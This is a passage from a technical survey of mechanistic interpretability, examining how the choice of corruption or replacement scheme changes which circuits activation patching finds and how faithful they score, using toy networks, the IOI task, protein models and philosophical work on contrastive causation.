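Consider a made-up network for the IOI task with only three components. F outputs 1 on any prompt that follows the template, whatever the names. D outputs 1 if a name appears twice and 0 if none does. W outputs +1 if John appears twice, −1 if Mary does and 0 if neither does. The network combines them into a margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John":

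$$\text{margin} = W \times (F + D)$$

John appears twice in the original prompt, so the margin is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. With the roles swapped, the margin is −1 × (1 + 1) = −2, and the network answers "John". With three different names, it is 0 × (1 + 0) = 0, so the network favors neither answer.

Patching overwrites one component on the original prompt and leaves the other two alone:

| Source of the replacement | Its values for F, D, W | Margin after replacing F | Margin after replacing D | Margin after replacing W |
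|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped prompt | 1, 1, −1 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Three different names | 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Zeros | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A component matters if replacing it moves the margin away from 2. Only W matters against the swapped prompt. Against three different names D matters too, and against zeros all three do. The check for faithfulness goes the other way, keeping the candidate circuit and replacing everything else:

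| Components kept | Margin with the rest from the swapped prompt | Margin with the rest from three different names | Margin with the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D and W | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| F, D and W | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The smallest circuit that keeps the full margin is {W} when tested against the swapped prompt, {D, W} against three different names, and {F, D, W} against zeros. In each case, it is the only circuit of that size or smaller that does so. The same circuit, {W}, therefore has a faithfulness of 1 against the swapped prompt and 0 against zeros.

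All three circuits are correct. The swapped prompt is also an IOI sentence with a repeated name, so {W} explains why the network prefers Mary to John, given that one of them appears twice. A sentence with three different names still has the IOI form, so {D, W} explains why the network prefers Mary by a margin of 2 instead of having no preference. Replacing everything with zeros removes the IOI form too, so {F, D, W} lists everything that contributes to the margin.

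The same pattern holds when the replacement values are averages. Over ordinary IOI prompts in which John and Mary are each the repeated name half the time, F averages 1, D averages 1 and W averages 0. Replacing D with its average changes nothing, so the circuit is again {W} and omits the repetition detector. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over sentences with three different names.

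The toy network also shows why zero is an arbitrary replacement value. Suppose the designer had replaced the repetition detector with a component N that outputs 0 when a name is repeated and 1 when none is, and had written the margin as W × (F + 1 − N). This network gives the same output as the old one on every prompt. But N is already 0 on the original prompt, so setting it to zero changes nothing, and the circuit against zeros shrinks to {F, W}. Against three different names the circuit is {N, W}, which has the same two roles as before. The circuit found with zeros can therefore depend on how the network encodes a fact, while replacement values from real prompts avoid this. Neither {F, W} nor {N, W} contains the other, so we can't assume that a circuit found with zeros contains the others.

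### Six choices behind one score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed the same dependence in a network with a known algorithm. They used Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know exactly how the model works. Their program, X-Proportion, reports at each position what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The attention head in the second layer has an edge from the input. It uses this edge only for the position of each character, and these positions are the same in every prompt.

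Activations from another prompt therefore preserve this edge's useful content, so the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does when zeros are used, because they destroy the position information. The edge plays the same role in this model as F does in the toy network. The earlier study that introduced ACDC tested search methods that used activations from other prompts, but it took as ground truth the circuit with the edge, which is the right one for zeros, so all the methods appeared to fall short. Miller and colleagues scored three methods against the circuit without the edge, after adapting two of them to work on edges, and all three recovered it perfectly.

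Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define such an experiment:

1. the size of the parts, which can be whole layers, heads, neurons or something finer
2. whether to replace a component's output for everything downstream, for a single recipient (an edge), or along one whole path from input to output
3. the replacement value
4. whether to replace it at every token position or only at some
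5. whether to put corrupted activations into the clean run or clean ones into the corrupted run
6. whether to replace the circuit itself or everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then varied some of these choices for the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had reported as recovering 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Replacing edges instead of whole components gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100 percent when they also respected the circuit's token positions. Ignoring token positions lowered the score. Using activations from individual three-name prompts instead of averages also gave lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only when they replaced whole components. The circuit scored higher on sentences where the right name comes second, and when the average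 included more prompts.

The method of averaging across prompts also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 4/4.5, or 89 percent, but averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues had divided the circuit's average by the model's, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures by averaging the percentages. Scores on individual prompts also varied widely around the average, with some in the tens of thousands of percent.

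*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread, scoring the same hand-built IOI circuit at 0.956 with averages, 0.906 with the best constants and 0.644 with activations from three-name prompts.

Only some of this variation comes from asking different questions. The order of averaging and the number of reference prompts are choices about measurement, which a researcher could make without deciding what the circuit should explain. The choice between replacing edges and replacing whole components is partly a matter of consistency, since Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by its edges needs a test on edges. The replacement value does change the question, and so does the direction of patching, which decides whether the experiment tests necessity or sufficiency. The IOI results also concern one fixed circuit whose scores change. Miller and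 colleagues infer that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit with another method, which is plausible, but only the compiled model, a tiny network, shows the correct circuit itself changing. Experiments have to measure whether the circuits found in trained models change in this way.

The choice of replacement had a large effect in another of their cases, the Sports Players task, in which a language model, Pythia 2.8B, has to say whether a named athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. With every component replaced by its average, the model chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than guessing. With every component's activation taken from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy fell to zero because it confidently named the other sport. Averaging removes the information about the athlete, as W = 0 does in the toy network, while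 the other prompt substitutes information about a different athlete, as W = −1 does.

### Whether the contrast belongs to the task

Miller and colleagues conclude from this that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". In a test of faithfulness, the replaced parts of the network still supply whatever the replacement has in common with the original, so the circuit only has to supply the difference. Changing the replacement therefore changes what the circuit has to do, even if the prompts and right answers stay the same. For the IOI task, Miller and colleagues suggest using zeros to include the mechanism that decides a name should come next, and averages to find the mechanism that picks the right name once a name is due.

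Mueller and colleagues make the same point about MIB. If the changed prompt swaps a name for a random one, the task becomes preferring the right person to a random name, rather than simply producing the right name. They add that the metric also defines the task. In the toy network, a researcher who only wanted "Mary" to score higher than "John" would accept {W} without D against three different names, since a margin of 1 is enough.

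Zhang and colleagues define a task more narrowly, as a set of prompts, a rule for the correct answers and a measure of success, and state the patching setting separately. The difference is mostly in wording, because they too evaluate every circuit together with its patching setting. On either definition, "the IOI circuit" is an incomplete description because it leaves out the patching setting.

Philosophers make a similar claim about causes. In an example from Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism*, a railway switch can send a train down a broken track to disaster, or to the station slowly on a local track or quickly on an express track. Someone sets it to local, and the passengers arrive. Setting it to local rather than broken caused them to arrive, but setting it to local rather than express only caused them to arrive slowly, since they would have arrived either way. Both statements about that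 one setting are true because they compare it with different alternatives.

One objection is that this makes circuits depend on the observer. Mechanistic interpretability is meant to find out what is inside a network, and if the researcher's choice of prompt decides what the circuit is, the circuit looks more like a fact about the researcher. Some in the field accept part of this objection. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter, since it depends on the concepts the interpreter already has and on what the explanation is for.

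Van Fraassen's theory of explanation faced a harsher version of the objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, van Fraassen let context determine both the set of alternatives and the relation an answer must have to the fact it explains. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon replied that without limits on this relation, anything could explain anything. For example, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of someone's death by the positions of the stars.

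The best reply is that choosing a question is separate from answering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people's interests decide what they want explained, and that this is harmless to theories of explanation that aim at objectivity. Those theories would be threatened if interests still decided what counted as an explanation after the question had been fully specified. Circuit research mostly avoids this problem because it fixes a measurable test: a component belongs in the circuit if replacing it changes the output. In the toy network, a researcher who chose the swapped prompt hoping to find the repetition detector, D, would not find it, because D has no effect there. No prompt from the template can put F in the circuit either, because F is 1 on all of them.

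Some philosophers would resist even this much relativity. On the view that Schaffer calls orthodox, every factor that made a difference is a cause, and context only affects which causes are worth mentioning. Applied to circuits, this suggests making one complete list of the parts that matter, from which each contrast selects a few. The circuit found with zeros can't be that list, because it leaves out the reversed detector N, which matters when the contrast uses three different names. One could instead take the union over every possible contrast, but in a language model that would include the parts that handle English grammar and everything else a prompt could change. The list would probably cover most of the network, which would make it accurate but too long to be useful.

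The reply assumes that a fully specified question has one answer, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several incompatible explanations can remain even when the explanatory goals and the tests are fixed.

### Choosing a contrast worth asking about

Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't determine which contrast a researcher should use. In philosophy, the lecture slides *Contrastive Causation* (2015) argue that contrasts resolve the paradoxes of causation only with an account of which contrasts are admissible, and that the context of the causal claim determines which ones are. For the IOI task, the context is usually a paper whose title describes it as an account of how the model does the task, and several contrasts fit that description about equally well.

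One way to choose a contrast is to start from the purpose of the explanation. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. On this view, someone who wants to stop a model from confusing two people should use the swapped prompt, because it isolates the choice between them. Someone who wants to predict the model's behaviour on unfamiliar sentences needs a broader contrast, since {W} omits the fact that the network behaves this way only when a name is repeated. *Causality is Key* adds that a test task supports strong conclusions only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal.

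The contrast with the highest faithfulness score may not be the most useful one. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the hand-built IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. With average activations, which gave the highest score, the circuit matched 99.5 percent of the model's right answers but only 15.2 percent of its errors. With activations from three-name prompts, which gave the lowest score, it matched 91.2 percent of the right answers and 40.6 percent of the errors. The circuit probably matched more errors partly because it made more mistakes in general, so the second setting isn't simply better. But someone studying why the model errs would learn little from the contrast with the highest score. Benchmarks such as MIB give every prompt a fixed counterfactual, which makes results comparable but does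 not show that the contrast suits any particular purpose.

In the loan example, by contrast, a fixed question about a fixed model had three good answers. Each answer becomes a separate question if a researcher uses it as the corrupted input. The researcher could treat the lender's rule as a small network with one component each for income, savings and debt, and compare the refused applicant with each approved version of her. If the approved version has an income of 60, only the income component differs, so it is the whole circuit. If she has savings of 15, the circuit is the savings component, and if she has no debt and savings of 10, it is the debt and savings components together. Each comparison has one definite answer, but the researcher has to choose which one to make.

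The toy IOI network gave a single smallest circuit for each contrast because the test required the full margin of 2. If the test only requires "Mary" to beat "John", then against zeros both {F, W} and {D, W} pass with a margin of 1, and removing any part from either circuit drops its margin to 0. The same contrast then gives two different circuits, just as the applicant got different answers. The lender's rule also has a threshold, and she can reach a score of 30 through her income or her savings.

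## Circuits found under different corruption schemes

The toy network shows that the replacement values can decide which circuit is right, but not how much they matter in a trained model. Researchers measure that either by repeating the search under another corruption scheme and comparing the parts they find, or by scoring a finished circuit again with different replacement values. Rescoring takes less compute, but it doesn't show whether a new search would have found a different circuit.

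### Noise against swapped words

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda repeated several well-known searches under two corruption schemes. One added noise to the embeddings of the key words, and the other replaced those words with similar ones. In both cases, they put clean activations back into the corrupted run and measured how much this recovered the correct answer.

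Zhang and Nanda began with a claim by Meng and colleagues, who had used noise and concluded that language models recall facts in the MLP blocks of their early-middle layers. They assembled 145 pairs of factual prompts for GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and restored five neighbouring MLP blocks at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replaced words. Depending on how many blocks they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced words.

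When GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, did addition and subtraction, however, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two schemes nearly matched. Zhang and Nanda call the effect of the corruption method rather unpredictable, but they don't claim that results from noise are false.

For the IOI task, they altered only the second "John", either by adding noise to it or by replacing it with "Mary", which swaps the roles in the prompt. They then restored each head of GPT-2 small in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. The table sorts the detected heads into the classes that Wang and colleagues found by hand. These include negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to, and induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current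 word.

| Corruption and metric | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) | Induction heads (of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Swapped name, KL divergence | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
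| Noise, KL divergence | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from its output distribution on the clean prompt. Every detected head belongs to the hand-built circuit, but both schemes miss most of that circuit. How much the schemes disagree depends on the metric. With logit difference, noise finds the seven heads that the swapped name finds, plus one more. With the probability of "Mary", the two lists share four heads out of nine.

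With the swapped prompt, the model gives "Mary" a probability of only 3 percent, so restoring a head that works against "Mary" can lower the probability by at most 3 points. The threshold for detection was a drop of 2.7 points, which is why one of the negative name movers went undetected. With noise, the probability of "Mary" is 13 percent, so restoring such a head can lower it by more.

Under noise, restoring head 0.10, in the first layer, made the model's answers worse by every metric, and the effect was large enough to count as a detection when measured by probability or KL divergence. This was unexpected because 0.10 is one of the duplicate token heads, which Wang and colleagues had found to help. Zhang and Nanda found that the head's usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared under noise. They think noise disturbs early layers most because those layers read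 the noisy embeddings directly.

More generally, they suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occurred in training, so its parts stop working as usual. On ordinary IOI prompts, the name movers give 58 percent of their attention to "Mary". The swapped prompt produces the same pattern with the names exchanged, but under noise the attention splits into 26 percent for "Mary" and 21 percent for "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers, recovers the whole logit difference on the swapped prompt but only about half of it under noise.

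Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it has another possible interpretation. Swapping names changes only which name is present, whereas noise can also remove the information that a name is present. Restoring the S-inhibition heads returns only some of what the noise removed, so we would expect a partial recovery even if the rest of the network were working normally. Their advice to replace words where possible, and to use noise only when no suitable replacement exists, is sound under either interpretation.

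### Which words to change

For the IOI task, which words were altered mattered more than whether they were altered by noise or replacement. In another experiment, Zhang and Nanda left the second "John" alone and altered the two names in the first clause, either by adding noise or by substituting random names. Measured by logit difference, both schemes found the same five heads: all three name movers and both negative name movers. Replacing the second "John" had found seven heads, and that list shares only three heads with this one, out of nine in all. For noise, the two lists share three heads out of ten.

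Zhang and Nanda attribute the difference to the information each alteration traces. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes which person is repeated and where that person first appears. Using new names in the first clause changes who the people are but not their positions. The direction of patching probably also matters, since they put clean activations into the corrupted run. If the corrupted prompt never mentions Mary, restoring a head that carries only the repeated name's position can't recover "Mary", but restoring a head that carries the name "Mary" can.

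On the greater-than task, however, two corruption schemes gave different results even though they altered the same word. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with two digits above 45. Zhang and Nanda either added noise to "45" or replaced it with "01". With logit difference as the metric, replacement found five heads and noise found eight, with three in common. The heads found by replacement matched earlier studies of the task fairly well, while those found by noise were scattered across the network.

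These lists show which heads matter individually, but they aren't complete circuits. Because the cut-off is two standard deviations, a small change in a head's effect can remove it from a list. Zhang and Nanda didn't measure how much the lists would vary with a fresh sample of prompts.

### Four ways to break a repeat in a protein

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to rerunning a whole circuit search under several corruption schemes. It examines ESM-3, a model trained to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice, sometimes with small changes. If one amino acid is hidden in one copy, the model can predict it from the other copy.

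To find the parts that do this, Pomerants and colleagues corrupted the copy without the gap. They compared circuits from four schemes:

- replacing every amino acid with its closest evolutionary substitute, so that KLRHQ becomes RIKYE
- replacing half of them with the least likely substitutes
- shuffling the order of the copy
- hiding the whole copy

For each scheme, Pomerants and colleagues added heads and MLP blocks in order of importance until the circuit reached 85 percent faithfulness. Close substitutes gave the smallest circuits at every level of faithfulness. When the two copies differed slightly, the close-substitute circuit had about 158 of the model's 1,152 heads and nearly all its MLP blocks. The other schemes' circuits contained most of these components and some others. When tested with another scheme's replacements, each circuit was about as faithful as the circuit found with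 those replacements.

They conclude that the choice of scheme affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it describes. The small circuit found with close substitutes still worked when the replacement preserved less chemical information, which supports their view that close substitutes simply rank the important parts better. The circuit could instead be small because close substitutes preserve some chemical information for the rest of the network to use, leaving the circuit less to do, as in the toy network when the replacement came from the swapped prompt. But then it should have failed when the replacement preserved less.

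Some overlap between such circuits is automatic because they all include most of the MLP blocks. Comparing individual neurons is more informative, since a circuit needs only about 3 percent of the neurons in each block. Pomerants and colleagues found that 83.29 percent of the neurons identified with close substitutes also appeared when they shuffled the copy instead. Swapping similar amino acids might itself favor neurons that respond to biological categories, such as groups of chemically similar amino acids, but 73.5 percent of these neurons also appeared with shuffling, so most of them don't depend on the substitution scheme.

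The four schemes were also likely to agree from the start. Pomerants and colleagues first tried milder versions, such as corrupting a fifth of the copy, and kept only schemes that damaged the model's predictions about equally. All four destroy the match between the two copies and leave the rest of the protein unchanged.

### The same prompts with another contrast

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) used the same target prompts, which show a behaviour, and changed only the contrast prompts. They built their circuits with sparse autoencoders rather than patching. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations into many features that are each active on few inputs. Two features in successive layers form an edge if they are active together and point in similar directions. An edge enters the circuit if it occurs more often on the target prompts than on the contrast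 prompts.

Researchers looked for circuits behind toxic text and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever view the user has expressed) in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The original contrast was non-toxic prompts for toxicity and multiple-choice questions of the same format for sycophancy. The table gives the edge overlap between the original circuit and the circuit from each new contrast.

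| New contrast | Toxicity | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of the same kind of prompt | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Random redraw of target and contrast prompts | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| General web pages | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The random redraw shows how much of the difference comes from sampling. For toxicity, the circuit found against web pages differs from the original far more than a redrawn circuit does, but the Wikipedia circuit differs only slightly more. For sycophancy, a new sample of the same kind of prompt keeps only a fifth of the edges, so the fall to zero is smaller than it looks.

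Saadatinia and colleagues also used each circuit to change the model's behaviour. The sycophancy circuits found using Wikipedia and web pages as contrasts had no effect. The researchers explain that the target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the new contrasts weren't, so the comparison could not separate sycophancy from the question format. The toxicity circuit found using web pages shared almost no edges with the original circuit but still reduced toxicity, though by less than the original did.

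### Neurons that matter only against zeros

The sharpest difference between two schemes comes from setting activations to zero. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. For each question, Yavuz set to zero the 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. This reduced the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 percent. As the usual check that the chosen neurons matter more than others, Yavuz also zeroed 12 random neurons, which changed almost nothing.

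Then Yavuz gave the same 12 neurons the values they take on other capital questions. The margin moved by 1 percent or less, whether or not the other question had the same right letter, because these neurons hardly vary. Their values have a typical size of 2.53 and typically differ by only 0.12 from their average on the other questions. Like F in the toy network, they affect the answer but have about the same value on every question, so they carry nothing about Paris in particular. When Yavuz chose neurons on the first ten questions and zeroed them on ten new ones, the margin still fell by 24 percent.

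A researcher who had only zeroed the neurons could easily have reported a circuit for capital cities. Yavuz chose the group by zeroing, so the experiment doesn't show which neurons a search using values from other questions would have found. A further experiment comes closer to showing this by selecting one group of neurons with each scheme.

A further experiment used two-step riddles, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, and from Simba to Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz chose the group of 12 neurons that most reduced the model's preference for "Scar" over "Simba" under each of two schemes. One scheme replaced the neurons' values with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the other set them to zero. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 10 or 11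 riddles each.

The groups had different effects:

- Copying raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer by 3.7.
- Zeroing lowered the right answer by 5.4 and raised the intermediate one by only 2.7.

In the largest of the three models, copying made the reply begin with the intermediate answer in 9 of 11 riddles, and zeroing in 6. The model normally outputs "Italy" when asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born. After copying it output "Leonardo da Vinci", and after zeroing it output "France". Copying supplies a foil because the copied values come from a question whose answer is Simba, while zeroing only removes the original values.

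The contrast between the schemes was less clean than this suggests. Replacing the zeroing group's values with those from an unrelated riddle did about as much damage as replacing them with zeros, so these neurons, unlike those for capital cities, vary with the question. Using values from an unrelated riddle in the copying group cut the margin by 85 to 92 percent, so much of that group's effect is general disruption. Yavuz compares what the groups do but doesn't count the neurons they share.

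### Old circuits with new replacements

A circuit that works with one set of replacement prompts can do badly with another. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) found this for three published circuits. The researchers who discovered the circuits had used replacements that closely matched the original prompts. For the IOI task, the replacement kept the place and the object and changed only the names. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let any prompt replace any other, and scored a million pairs for each task by the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, where 0 is a perfect match.

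| Task | Mean divergence, matched prompts | Mean divergence, unmatched prompts |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| Completing a Python function's description | 1.38 | 3.91 |
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 2.09 |

In the worst IOI case, Sean gave a basketball to Tiffany in the original prompt, and Daniel gave a drink to someone in a garden in the replacement. The model predicted "Tiffany" and the circuit predicted "them". In the Python task, seven of the ten worst cases had the same replacement prompt, which listed an argument called "file". In most of those seven, the circuit predicted "file" although the original prompt had no such argument.

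uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test on the grounds that Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit never mentions places or objects, so changing them should make no difference. That is a fair challenge to the account. But the KL divergence covers every word the model might say next, and how likely "the" or "her" is may well depend on the place and the object. A circuit found by holding these constant had no need to supply them. The unmatched prompts therefore ask for more than the circuit's discoverers did, and part of the rise in divergence follows from that. Another part is real failure. Even with matched prompts, there were cases in which the circuit gave the object back to the giver, as in "Jacob gave a necklace to Jacob".

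Changing the replacement can also change which of two circuits looks better. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took known circuits and made many variants of the same size by swapping some of their parts for parts outside the circuit. For each pair of variants, they first determined which did better on unseen prompts, with replacements from other prompts. Doing better meant more often giving a year later than the starting one on the greater-than task, and more often giving the model's own answer on the other tasks. They then scored faithfulness under each scheme and counted how often the score favoured the variant that had done worse.

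| Task | Replacements from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python description | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

In the column for other prompts, both rankings used the same scheme, so the 4 to 8 percent comes from the different metrics and prompts. Anything above that baseline comes from the scheme. On the greater-than task, a ranking based on zeros was no better than chance, and the variant it wrongly ranked higher gave a valid year about 26 percentage points less often.

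Geng and colleagues see these reversals as a fault in faithfulness scores. They argue that replacing the rest of the network changes the conditions in which the circuit runs, so circuits that suit the new conditions score higher. In support, they restored some of the model's real signals, which reversed 96 of 100 selected cases. But their own reference measure uses replacements from other prompts, so any scheme that removes different information will disagree with it. When the replacements are zeros, as in the toy network, a circuit also needs the parts that carry constant signals. Because the circuit's size is fixed, including these parts leaves fewer connections for the information that varies. So a good share of the disagreement for zeros probably arises because zero replacement tests for something different.

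The corruption scheme can also change how circuits found by different methods rank. Zhang and colleagues scored four circuits for the Python task. The hand-built circuit scored highest with averages (1.02) and lowest with other prompts (0.77). A circuit from EAP-IG, an automated method that estimates each connection's importance from gradients, scored lowest with averages (0.65) and highest with the constants that do least harm (1.04). The four circuits differ in size, so this is a weaker test than the pairs Geng and colleagues built.

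Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one of their results on circuits for subject-verb agreement using values from other prompts, averages and zeros as replacements. They found no difference between these schemes that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They also note that a result can be statistically significant under one scheme but not another without the results conflicting. However, the circuits were right only 33 to 51 percent of the time when zeros were used, so there was little to compare.

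### Same information, similar circuits

In most of these results, schemes find similar parts of the network if they remove the same information and different parts if they don't. The four ways of breaking a protein repeat found similar parts, as did noise and replacement applied to the same IOI names. For the capital cities, using zeros and using values from other questions removed different information and found different parts.

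The greater-than task doesn't fit the rule well, because noise and replacement altered the same two digits but agreed on only three heads out of ten. Noise may also have erased the fact that the digits were a number. But if every disagreement counts as proof that the schemes removed different information, the rule can't be shown to be wrong. To test it, a researcher would have to say beforehand what each scheme removes and which parts should therefore appear in the circuit. This is possible in the toy network because its parts are known, and it would also be possible in models with compiled or trained-in mechanisms.

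The evidence is also thin. A clean test would change only the contrast, search for the circuit again each time, and compare the differences with the variation between repeated searches under one scheme. Among patching studies, Pomerants and colleagues come closest, but they used one protein model and chose schemes for their similar effects. Saadatinia and colleagues varied only the contrast and included a random redraw, but their method doesn't use patching. Zhang and Nanda searched for individual heads, and Yavuz for groups of 12 neurons. The other experiments kept the circuits fixed and changed the replacements, so they measure how much a circuit's score depends on the contrast, not how much the circuit itself does.

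## Many circuits for the same contrast

Suppose a network's output is max(P, Q), the larger of two components' values. Both components are 1 on the original input and 0 on the corrupted one, so the network outputs 1 on the original and 0 on the corrupted. An experimenter keeps some components at their original values and takes the rest from the corrupted input:

| Components kept | Output | Faithfulness |
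|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 1 |
| P and Q | 1 | 1 |

P and Q are redundant, so removing either one alone leaves the behaviour unchanged, and restoring either one alone brings it back in full. {P} and {Q} are therefore both minimal faithful circuits for the same contrast, and they share no components.

When a network needs only one of two components, a program that starts with the whole network and deletes unneeded components will delete whichever of the two it tries first and keep the other. The circuit it reports therefore depends on the order of the search.

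Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this arrangement an OR gate. They describe circuits as combinations of OR gates, AND gates (which need all their inputs) and ADDER gates (where each input contributes a share). They prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes every edge into the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge, which can be any of them, into each OR gate. Ten separate OR gates with two inputs each would therefore allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 circuits of the same size and faithfulness. Chen and colleagues think this is largely why discovery methods return different circuits from run to run.

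### Causes that removal misses

Philosophers call a case like max(P, Q) overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes and each is enough by itself. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it breaks. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw caused the bottle to break. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that patching experiments rely on this definition, so they systematically miss redundant components.

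If Suzy's rock reaches the bottle first, Billy's does nothing, though it would have broken the bottle if hers had missed. Philosophers call this preemption. Mueller counts the backup heads in the IOI task as an example, since they take over only when researchers knock out the name movers. Preemption is easier to discover than overdetermination. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, backup components typically compensate for only part of the loss, about 70 percent in one study, so removing the main component still has a visible effect. A second round of removals then reveals the backup. With overdetermination, removing either component alone has no effect, so the researcher doesn't know which pairs to try.

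Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components that push towards the same answer mostly add up, so each component makes a measurable difference. More recently, Bayat Makou and colleagues described a possible case in models that write out their reasoning before answering, where several pathways promote the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text. They regard these pathways as interchangeable.

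A loose cut-off can also produce several circuits when the components aren't redundant, as it did in the toy IOI network. If the output were P + Q, a researcher who required 85 percent of it would need both components, but one who required only 50 percent would again find two circuits. Mueller notes more generally that researchers measure effects on a continuous scale, then use a cut-off to decide which components count as causes.

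### Every circuit in a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and three co-workers, counts the circuits that pass a test by trying every possible one in very small networks. The researchers' main example had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. They then ran every subnetwork by itself and counted it as a perfect circuit if it got every test case right. They found 85 perfect circuits.

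Next they asked what each circuit computes. An interpretation assigns a logic gate to each neuron so that the gates fit the neurons' activations. Activations can take any value but a gate outputs only 0 or 1, so an interpretation needs a threshold between high and low, and several thresholds may be possible. In one network, a neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the threshold is −0.003, and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) if it is 0.321. Each choice changes what the later neurons have to compute. The 85 circuits averaged 535.8 interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

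They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and looking for neurons that carry out its intermediate steps. To test a candidate, they copied its value from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms they tried on this network fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match their steps to neurons.

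In further networks trained on various logic gates, as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The true number of interpretations is higher, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 percent of the network.

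Training also affected the number of explanations. It fell when a network of fixed size had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average total of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. As a larger test, the researchers trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

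Sampling error can't explain the XOR counts, since XOR has only four inputs and the search covered every subnetwork. But the counts exaggerate the number of rival explanations. The 85 circuits need not be minimal, so some probably consist of another circuit plus unnecessary components. Some of the algorithms also differ only in wording. Of the four algorithms that passed the test in one network, one computes "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another computes "it is not true that both are 1 or neither is". They use the same two neurons, and swapping the labels 0 and 1 on both neurons turns one algorithm into the other. Other algorithms differ in substance, since either of two neurons in that network could represent "at least one input is 1", and both choices passed the test perfectly.

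### Subsets of twelve neurons

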